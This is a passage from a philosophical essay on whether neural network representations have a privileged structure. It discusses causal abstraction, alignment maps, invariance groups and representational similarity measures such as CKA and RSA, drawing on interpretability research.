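The analogy is looser in other respects. Newman's relations can be arbitrary sets of pairs, whereas the causal relations in a network are fixed, because its actual weights process the result of each swap. But we are free to choose how to define variables over the activations, and this freedom alone is enough to make the causal claim trivial. Restricting structure to causal relations therefore moves the choice from relations to variables without solving Newman's problem. The experiments also have no counterpart in Newman's argument. A relation on a set exists whether or not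 anyone finds it, but Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on some swaps and tested them on others, so the maps did more than memorise the training swaps.

A realist about causal structure must therefore restrict the alignment maps, which again means choosing an invariance group. Suppose an engineer changes every activation vector h of a layer to g(h), for some invertible g, and makes the next layer undo the change. If φ aligned the old layer with an algorithm, then φ combined with g⁻¹ aligns the new one, because it gives the same coordinates, the same swaps and the same answers. If the permitted maps form a group that contains g, the best possible IIA is the same for both layers, but otherwise it can differ. For distributed alignment search with orthogonal matrices, the best possible IIA is therefore unchanged by any g in O(d). But a stretch can make the directions of two variables oblique,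 and then no orthogonal map lets us change one variable exactly without disturbing the other, although a map in GL(d) does.

Requiring φ and its inverse to be continuous doesn't help much. For any finite set of swaps, φ has to send finitely many activation vectors to finitely many chosen points, and in two or more dimensions some continuous deformation can always do that. The 100% scores also came from reversible networks built from continuous functions, which already meet this requirement.

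### Restricting the maps

Researchers commonly permit only linear maps, and there is some evidence for this choice. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of orthogonal maps rose with the model's own accuracy during training and came close to perfect only at the end, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer reversible network was near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representations but say they cannot formalize the intuition. But the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

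A more principled argument for linear encoding is that later layers begin by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so they can easily use a variable encoded in a linear direction. This makes linear encoding likely but does not guarantee it. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can encode a symbol's position by the size of its vector and its identity by the vector's direction, so that one line holds the symbols of several positions. Geiger and colleagues, who cite this case, knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Even if all variables were encoded linearly, a realist would still have to choose between O(d), which requires different variables to occupy perpendicular directions, and GL(d), which doesn't. Which directions are perpendicular depends on whether one uses the ordinary inner product or the causal inner product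 of the last layer.

Penalising complexity allows nonlinear maps but favours simple ones. The Pythia results make this approach attractive. A random model needed reversible networks with more layers to reach perfect IIA, but later in training one or two layers were enough. Simpler maps also gradually did better in the small equality networks. One could say that a network implements an algorithm to the extent that a simple map reveals it, and that training makes the algorithm easier to reveal.

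But someone must still decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled this question for probes, small models trained to predict a feature from a layer's activations. Maps under a complexity limit also don't form a group. If one eight-layer map relates X to Y and another relates Y to Z, the combined map from X to Z may need sixteen layers. So "same structure up to a map of at most eight layers" is not an equivalence relation, and a realist who adopts it can speak only of degrees of similarity.

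Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and defend causal abstraction. They hold that a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system under some class of re-descriptions, and that a claim of implementation includes the choice of class. If all re-descriptions are allowed, the theorem shows in what sense the network implements any suitable algorithm, and its proof gives a method for controlling the network in the algorithm's terms. They consider this minimal notion of implementation useful, but say that not every true claim of implementation explains much.

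Their example is a rival circuit for hierarchical equality with two internal values. D₁ records whether the first two objects match. D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and then copies to the output. The answer agrees with D₁ exactly when the second pair matches, so we can recover B₁ and B₂ by re-describing (D₁, D₂) as D₁ together with whether D₁ and D₂ agree. Under this re-description, every swap gives the answer that the first algorithm predicts. Yet many people would deny that the circuit runs that algorithm, because it never compares the last two objects on their own. In this case, restricting re-descriptions to linear maps supports their intuition, because whether two values agree is not a linear function of them.

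Geiger and colleagues attribute the intuition to our usual expectation that a good explanation will help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. If a child who knows shapes and faces really compares each pair separately, we can expect her to cope with up and down arrows once she can tell them apart. The rival circuit gives no reason to expect this, since its single-step answer might cover only familiar objects. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located by linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

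Generalisation can rule out some of the trivial maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps on one set of names and tested them on entirely different names, the IIA was low, so the 100% score did not extend beyond familiar names. Smithson's restriction is similar, admitting only structures that explain successful predictions. Both restrictions have the same limits, because two maps may generalise equally well to one set of new inputs and differently to another. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restriction to differ between kinds of systems and tasks.

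### Activations that no input produces

The proof of the theorem depends on sending swapped states to activation vectors that no input produces. Ordinary interventions also create such vectors, though unintentionally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a class of inputs fills a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the rightmost point with the second coordinate of the topmost point gives a point √2 times r from the centre, outside the disc. They show that enough swaps will produce points outside any region that isn't a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on real models, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that the activations after the intervention differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among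 themselves.

This isn't a problem when an intervention moves an activation vector only in directions that the following weights ignore, since later computation is then unaffected. But an intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the network never takes. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three later units is active, but on natural inputs of class A only the first or second unit is ever active. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B moves it to class A, but in one of the two cases it does so by activating the third unit. The experiment would seem to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, although the network never uses the third unit to recognise natural inputs of that class.

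Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps a swapped vector close to the average of natural vectors with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% in both cases. Alignments with smaller distances also did better on a part of the data they were not trained on.

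Requiring interventions to stay close to natural activations would not by itself defeat the triviality theorem. If the network outputs yes without a tie at some natural activation vector, and its later layers are continuous, it also outputs yes at every vector close enough to that one, and there are uncountably many of these. The construction can therefore place each mixed combination as near as we like to a natural vector with the same variable values, provided some input has those values. Such a map would send neighbouring activations to distant coordinates. To exclude it, we would again have to restrict the maps, for example by limiting how much φ may stretch distances.

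### Several perfect explanations

Even a very strict class of maps may allow several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively. They allowed no rotation and assigned the variables directly to groups of units.

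They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 assignments of logic gates to its units that were consistent with its activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms instead and found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm, that had perfect IIA and met their criterion for minimality.

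As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but adding gates beyond four did not reduce it further. These are toy networks, and nobody can enumerate the explanations of a large network. But when Méloux and colleagues searched the last layers of a larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 circuits.

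A structural realist can disregard some of this variety. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a structuralist might treat these as two realisations of one structure. That reply doesn't help when two different algorithms both pass every test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets us predict and control behaviour, and compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities and make the same predictions. A realist needs more than usefulness, and would look for what the rival explanations have in common.

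Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test for whether two networks share an interpretation doesn't require knowing what that interpretation is. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in its behaviour on the task, then check whether a variant's representations are closer to its parent's or to the other network's. If the networks share an interpretation, the two outcomes should be about equally likely. Their score, congruity, is 1 for an even split and 0 if the variants are always closer to their own parent.

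In one experiment, 100 networks were built for each of six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between networks with different algorithms that sort the list first, and 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that count. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, which earlier work had found to use different circuits, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

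Like causal abstraction, the definition needs a restricted class of maps. If any one-to-one map may serve as an alignment, every network that solves the task and meets the other conditions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem implements every algorithm that fits it. Algorithms of similar size then have nearly the same implementations, so the definition treats them as equivalent even if one sorts and the other counts. Sun and Toneva's test avoids this by measuring how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into the other's. The test also relies on having identified the components that don't matter, and there were 85 ways to do that in Méloux and colleagues' small network.

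## Is the privileged structure relative to what uses it?

An intervention on a layer changes the network's output only if some later part of the network uses what the intervention altered. This suggests that a relation among activations is a real part of a representation if some later process uses it. Different processes may use different relations, so a layer could have one structure for an attention head and another for the final classifier.

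### Relations that something exploits

Philosophers of cognitive science developed this view to explain what makes a brain state a representation. Their model is a map, on which distances between dots correspond to distances between cities. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes the definition of such a correspondence from Nicholas Shea. Let a vehicle be a physical state that carries a representation, V a relation between vehicles, and H a relation between things in the world. The vehicles structurally correspond to the things if some function f from vehicles to things satisfies

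V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂)), for every pair of vehicles.

Correspondences of this kind are almost as easy to find as Newman's relations. Shea therefore also requires the relation between the vehicles to affect later computation or behaviour.

Artiga shows that "exploiting" a relation can mean several things. Crickets have cells that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast with ultrasound as without it, and a drug raises the ratio to 100. The cricket would escape from bats as often as before, as long as fast firing still went with ultrasound, so it uses the cell's two states but not the relation between them. The example illustrates a general test. We have some evidence that a system exploits the correspondence between V and H if strengthening the correspondence makes the system more successful and weakening it makes the system less successful.

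Shea's own reading is stricter and requires some component to be sensitive to the relation itself. On one hypothesis about vision, the neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in synchrony when both properties belong to the same object, and other neurons detect the synchrony. Still stricter readings require the system to perform several kinds of operation on the vehicles, or to use them when the things they stand for are absent. A rat seems to do the latter when the cells for places along a route fire in order before it sets off.

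Several philosophers have argued that the states of neural networks correspond structurally to what the networks are about. Artiga replies that they still have to show that the networks use the correspondence. Read strictly, this requires some component to respond to the relations between states, which is a particular problem for a network that classifies one photograph at a time. The activations for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog never occur together, so no component can respond to the distance between them. But the later layers apply the same weights to both. If a later unit has weights w, its inputs for the two photographs differ by w·(h − h′), where h and h′ are the two activation vectors. The difference between the vectors therefore affects what the network does, although nothing in the network measures it. Attention heads meet the strict requirement more clearly, since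 a head computes the dot product of vectors from two different tokens.

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, also require that later mechanisms exploit a representation, and specifically that its geometry affect mechanisms that detect errors. They stress that one vehicle can serve several users. For example, one processing stream may classify a pattern of activity in the visual cortex by shape while another classifies it by motion. They concede that RSA provides little evidence about whether anything exploits the patterns it finds.

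Marco Facchin doubts that neural vehicles have such structure at all. As Mamak and Miłkowski report his objection, researchers find similarities among units they chose themselves, such as the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner records, and these units don't match the brain's own format. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that an instrument with limited resolution can still detect a real pattern. Artificial networks avoid this mismatch, because the activations that a researcher records are the numbers that the later layers receive. But no later layer receives the table of distances that representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes from those activations, so researchers still need to show that the distances make a difference to anything in the network.

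### Matching readers to structures

To make the view precise, we can define a reader as any process that computes an output from a layer's activations. A transformation of the activations makes no difference to a kind of reader if readers of that kind can compute exactly the same outputs after it as before, perhaps with different weights. The invertible transformations that meet this condition form a group.

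A linear reader computes Xw from the representation matrix X, where w is a list of weights. If the weights can take any value, they can undo any invertible linear map A applied to X, so the group of linear maps that leave the reader's possible outputs unchanged is GL(d).

Now suppose that the length of w may not exceed c. The available outputs are Xw for every w in a ball of radius c, and after the transformation they are XAw for every w in the same ball. If the columns of X are linearly independent, the two sets of outputs coincide only if A maps the ball onto itself, so A must belong to O(d). The limit on weights also makes distance matter, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the largest difference the reader can produce between two inputs is c‖h − h′‖. With c = 1, it can separate network A's cat from the truck by 4. If we halve unit 1, it can separate them by only 2, whereas an unrestricted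 reader could restore the original separation by doubling its weight on unit 1.

The group of transformations that make no difference depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Limiting their squared length gives O(d). If we instead limit the sum of their absolute values to c, the largest separation between two representations is c times their largest difference on any single unit, and only reorderings and sign flips of the units make no difference. Weight decay penalises squared length, which is a reason to prefer the measure that gives O(d).

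A reader that applies a nonlinear function to each unit before using any weights has a different group, which for ReLU contains only permutations and positive rescalings. But the next layer of a network multiplies the activations by a matrix first, so it is a linear reader. Whether a layer could have produced a set of activations is a separate question from whether a reader can use them. No ReLU layer could produce network B's negative activations, yet a linear reader can compute the same outputs from network B's activations as from network A's.

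A nearest-neighbour reader gives an input the label of the closest labelled input. In network A, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, so the cat gets the label "animal". After we halve unit 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the truck, and its label becomes "vehicle". For a given set of inputs, any map that keeps the nearest neighbours the same leaves the labels unchanged. But the only linear maps that keep them the same for every possible set of inputs are rotations and reflections, with or without uniform scaling.

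| Reader | Transformations that make no difference | What the reader can use |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with an answer for each exact activation vector | All one-to-one maps | Which inputs have distinct representations |
| Linear, any weights | GL(d) | Linear relations between inputs |
| Linear, limited length of weights | O(d) | Lengths, angles and distances |
| Linear, limited sum of absolute weights | Permutations and sign flips | Sizes of differences on single units |
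| ReLU on each unit, then linear | Permutations and positive rescalings | Ratios among each unit's responses |
| Nearest neighbours, on given inputs | Any map that preserves the neighbours | Local neighbourhoods |

If the linear readers can add a constant to their output, translating the representations also makes no difference to what they can compute. For the lookup table, the only structure left is the number of distinct representations, which is Newman's minimal structure.

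### What the readers say about similarity scores

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) that familiar similarity scores measure how well the best linear readers of two layers agree. Let z be a target, a list of n numbers with one for each input, and choose the weights that maximise

z·Xw − ½‖w‖².

The first term rewards output that resembles the target, and the second penalises large weights. The best weights are Xᵀz, so the reader's output is XXᵀz = Kz, where K is the kernel matrix of X. The best reader of the other layer outputs Lz, where L is that layer's kernel matrix. If the entries of z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average dot product of the two outputs is Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing by the product of the two outputs' root-mean-square lengths gives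 linear CKA.

If we penalise the size of the output instead of the weights, the average agreement is the sum of the squared canonical correlations, so the score is a version of CCA. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts. The reverse holds only when a few directions carry most of the variance.

The readers for the square and the rectangle give the same output for targets that vary with unit 1, but the rectangle's reader gives an output nine times as large for targets that vary with unit 2. On this interpretation, the CKA score of 0.78 averages over such targets. But it treats every random labelling of the inputs as equally important, whereas the later layers of a network need only a few of them.

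*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the choice of reader explicit by fixing a family of permitted predictors. It defines usable information as how much a representation reduces the prediction error of the best predictor in that family. To compare two layers, it measures how much of each layer's variance the best permitted map from the other explains, and takes the lower result as the score. The square and the rectangle score −1 if only rotations and reflections are allowed, 0.80 if uniform scaling is also allowed, and 1.00 if any linear map is allowed. The first score is negative because no rotation or reflection can shrink the rectangle to the size of the square.

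In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image networks, the score always rose with the size of the family of predictors, necessarily, because the best predictor in a larger family can't be worse. More informatively, CKA and RSA closely tracked the score for rotations with scaling (R² = 0.94 and 0.91), although Almudévar and Ortega tested this only in fully connected networks. They conclude that there is no universal measure of similarity and that users must choose the family to suit their application.

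Similarity also depends on the task. Two layers that are equally useful for sorting photographs into 100 classes are equally useful for sorting them into 20 broader classes, but the reverse need not hold. Almudévar and Ortega often found that two layers could replace each other with little loss of accuracy even though a permitted map could not reconstruct the activations of at least one layer well from those of the other.

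Whether two layers match can therefore depend on what reads them. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, and gave some of them an extra objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. All the networks were about 98.5% accurate. The extra objective did not significantly change similarity to the ordinary networks by RSA (0.96 with or without it), CKA (0.98) or Procrustes (0.94 against 0.95). But a measure that compares the arrangement of units, treating each column of X as a point, fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The altered networks were also less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28% against 32%).

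As expected, RSA, CKA and Procrustes did not detect the change in the units, since a rotation can rearrange the units' responses without changing any distance. The blur result suggests that the arrangement of units matters, but the difference is small and the extra objective may have changed other things. Two networks can also have matching distances among clear digits but different distances among blurred ones.

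Bertram and colleagues found one exception in recordings from mouse visual cortex. When they selected neurons with similar response patterns instead of neurons that covered the whole range, RSA and CKA scores stayed high, but in one dataset a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20. The selection therefore destroyed relations that the classifier needs.

### Distances that survive any change of coordinates

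In the table of readers, a larger group of ignored transformations generally leaves less structure in the activations taken alone. If we keep the reader together with the activations, we can still recover distances after re-describing the layer in any smooth way.

Let F be everything that the network computes after the layer, so that the activation vector h leads to the output F(h). Let J be the Jacobian of F at h, which is the matrix of its partial derivatives. A small step δ in the activations changes the output by about Jδ, and the squared length of this change is

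‖Jδ‖² = δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀJ.

Mathematicians call G the metric pulled back from the output. It gives every small step in the layer a length, and adding up these lengths along a path gives the path's length. The distance between two activation vectors is the length of the shortest path between them. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the same construction to pull a hidden layer's ordinary distances back to the inputs. Applying it between the hidden layer and the output extends their method.

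Now let g be any smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth. Replace h by g(h) and make the rest of the network undo the change before continuing. If A is the Jacobian of g, the step δ becomes Aδ, J becomes JA⁻¹, and the pulled-back metric becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹. The squared length of the step is then

(Aδ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹)(Aδ) = δᵀGδ,

which is what it was before. All path lengths and distances therefore stay the same.

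If the rest of network A outputs (2h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the layer's two units, then G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Re-describing the layer by the map g(h₁, h₂) = (h₁, h₂ + h₁²) bends straight lines into curves. It moves the cat from (1, 2) to (1, 3), the dog from (1, 5) to (1, 6), and the truck from (5, 2) to (5, 27).

| Pair | Straight-line distance before | Straight-line distance after | Pulled-back distance, before and after |
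|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat and truck | 4 | 24.3 | 8 |
| Dog and truck | 5 | 21.4 | 8.5 |

At the cat's new position, the metric has the rows (8, −2) and (−2, 1). A step of 0.1 in unit 1 used to have length 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. That step is now approximately (0.1, 0.2), and its squared length is 8 × 0.01 − 4 × 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.04, so its length is still 0.2.

The group in this example contains every smooth invertible re-description, so it is much larger than GL(2), yet none of these re-descriptions changes the distances. The causal inner product of a language model's last layer is a special case, in which we measure a change of output by the variance of the changes in log-probability across the vocabulary.

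One limit of the construction is that it requires a way of measuring distance in the output, so some of the choice reappears there. For example, if we use probabilities instead of their logarithms, changes among very unlikely answers barely affect the distance. Another limit is that it gives length zero to any step that doesn't affect the output.

The third limit matters most to a realist about individual layers. When a small change to a photograph alters the activations in every layer, the metrics pulled back from the final output give these alterations the same length in all of them, because each metric measures the same change in output. The metrics can differ between layers only on steps that no change of input produces, such as those made by intervening on the activations. To learn what is specific to a layer, we would have to pull the metric back from a nearer part of the network, such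 as the next layer, and justify a measure of distance there.

### One group, many levels, or none

One could hold that a single group of transformations is right for every reader, even though readers vary. Kornblith and colleagues' arguments for O(d) come close to this position. It is difficult to defend for a whole network, because some components are unaffected by any invertible linear map and others aren't.

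A realist could instead hold that every level in the hierarchy of nested groups is real. Two layers may then share their linear relations but not their distances, and both facts describe the world. This works for O(d) inside GL(d), since agreement on distances implies agreement on linear relations. But some groups, such as the ReLU group and O(d), are not nested. The hierarchy also includes the level at which no transformation is ignored. If every level is real, individual activations are as real as distances, and structural realism is no longer a distinctive position.

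A pluralist who ties structure to purpose avoids this consequence by counting only the relations that matter for a given reader and task. Almudévar and Ortega's account fits this position, although they present the choice of predictors as a practical freedom, not a claim about what is real.

The remaining position is that the modeller imposes the structure. The best evidence for it is that researchers often have no reason to choose one distance measure over another. Grujičić makes this argument about comparisons between image networks and the brain in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Correlation distance ignores the overall level of activity, so using it implies that later brain areas don't need that level to tell animals from objects, whereas using Euclidean distance implies that they may use it. Grujičić concludes that the two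 measures pick out different mechanisms.

Her example is a 2014 brain-scanning study by Ramírez and colleagues of faces seen from five angles. They compared the hypothesis that each neuron in a face-responsive region prefers a single view with the hypothesis that each responds alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. Correlation distance favoured the single-view hypothesis, but Euclidean distance could not distinguish between the two.

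This is a problem for Mamak and Miłkowski, who set aside the choice of metric because they hold that a representational space is still a representational space if researchers apply the metric consistently. Here, two metrics, each applied consistently, led to different conclusions.

Grujičić allows that something could decide between the measures, but complains that researchers usually don't try to find it. She suggests checking whether networks that are similar by a given measure also make similar errors, and regards intervening on the networks' activity as the best test. In an artificial network, the mechanism can sometimes decide between the measures, as when LayerNorm removes the mean and scale of each vector before a block processes it.

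Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, examined the philosophical assumptions of five influential machine learning papers. None fitted structural realism. Three fitted what Culcu calls structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs imposed on experience for organisation and prediction. This sample can't show what researchers in the field believe, because it has only five papers, classified by one person and chosen partly because that person could understand them. The papers' topics include interpretability and explainable reinforcement learning, but not the comparison of layers.

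Culcu's category also combines the claim that a network's architecture, data and training shaped a representation with the claim that the researcher's description creates its structure. The first is enough for Culcu to count the representation as a construct, but only the second conflicts with realism. Training can construct something that exists whether or not anyone describes it, just as builders can construct a bridge.

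### Is pluralism still realism?

An instrumentalist treats descriptions of structure as tools for prediction and does not ask whether they are true. Pluralism may seem to be the same view if users choose the structure to suit their purposes.

The pluralist can reply that once we choose a reader, the answer no longer depends on us. Similarly, a train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but is fixed once we choose the platform. If we specify a linear reader with weights of length at most 1, it can separate the cat from the truck by at most 4, and this is a fact about network A whatever our purposes.

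This reply is correct, but it proves too much if any reader is allowed. For the coin-tossed graph on 1,024 inputs, a reader could look up two activation vectors in a table and output whether a line joins their nodes. Once we fix this reader, its answers don't depend on us either. Every relation has a reader like this, so structure relative to possible readers is as trivial as the structure in Newman's objection, much as unrestricted alignment maps made causal abstraction trivial.

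If the privileged structure is relative to what uses it, a realist needs the users to be parts of the network. An attention head reads the residual stream whether or not anyone studies it, whereas a probe is a researcher's tool. What a probe can extract is still a fact about the representations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. On this version of pluralism, we choose which part of the network to ask about, and the network's processing determines which relations matter to that part.

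If we consider only existing readers, the invariance groups in the table no longer apply, because they belong to kinds of reader whose weights can change, and a trained network's weights are fixed. If the next layer gives unit 2 a weight of zero, its output is the same for the cat and the dog, although another linear reader could separate them by 3. GL(d) and O(d) therefore describe what readers of a certain kind could do after retraining. An ontic structural realist who thinks that structure concerns what would happen under various conditions may accept such facts, but then has to explain why retraining is one of the relevant conditions. Interventions and the pulled-back metric avoid this question because they test the reader as it is.

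A layer can also have several readers. In a transformer, every later block reads the residual stream. A transformation leaves the whole network unaffected only if it leaves every reader unaffected, and the transformations that do so again form a group. If one reader is invariant under O(d) and another only under permutations and positive rescalings, the only transformations that affect neither are permutations. A pluralist can thus attribute a structure to the layer for each reader, and a richer one for all its readers together. Which structure is relevant depends on whether we want to explain one later process or the whole network.

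Artiga has a more general worry about explaining representation by structure that something exploits. Simple detectors also depend on structural correspondences, so a rat's internal map may be a clear case of representation because the rat uses it in a sophisticated way, and not because of the correspondence. The parallel worry for networks is that the weights that process the activations explain the output, and the relations among activations are only what those weights act on. A structural realist can answer that both are needed, because the same weights would give different outputs if the activations were related differently. But this answer places the structure in the relation between the inputs' representations and the weights that process them, rather than in the representations alone.
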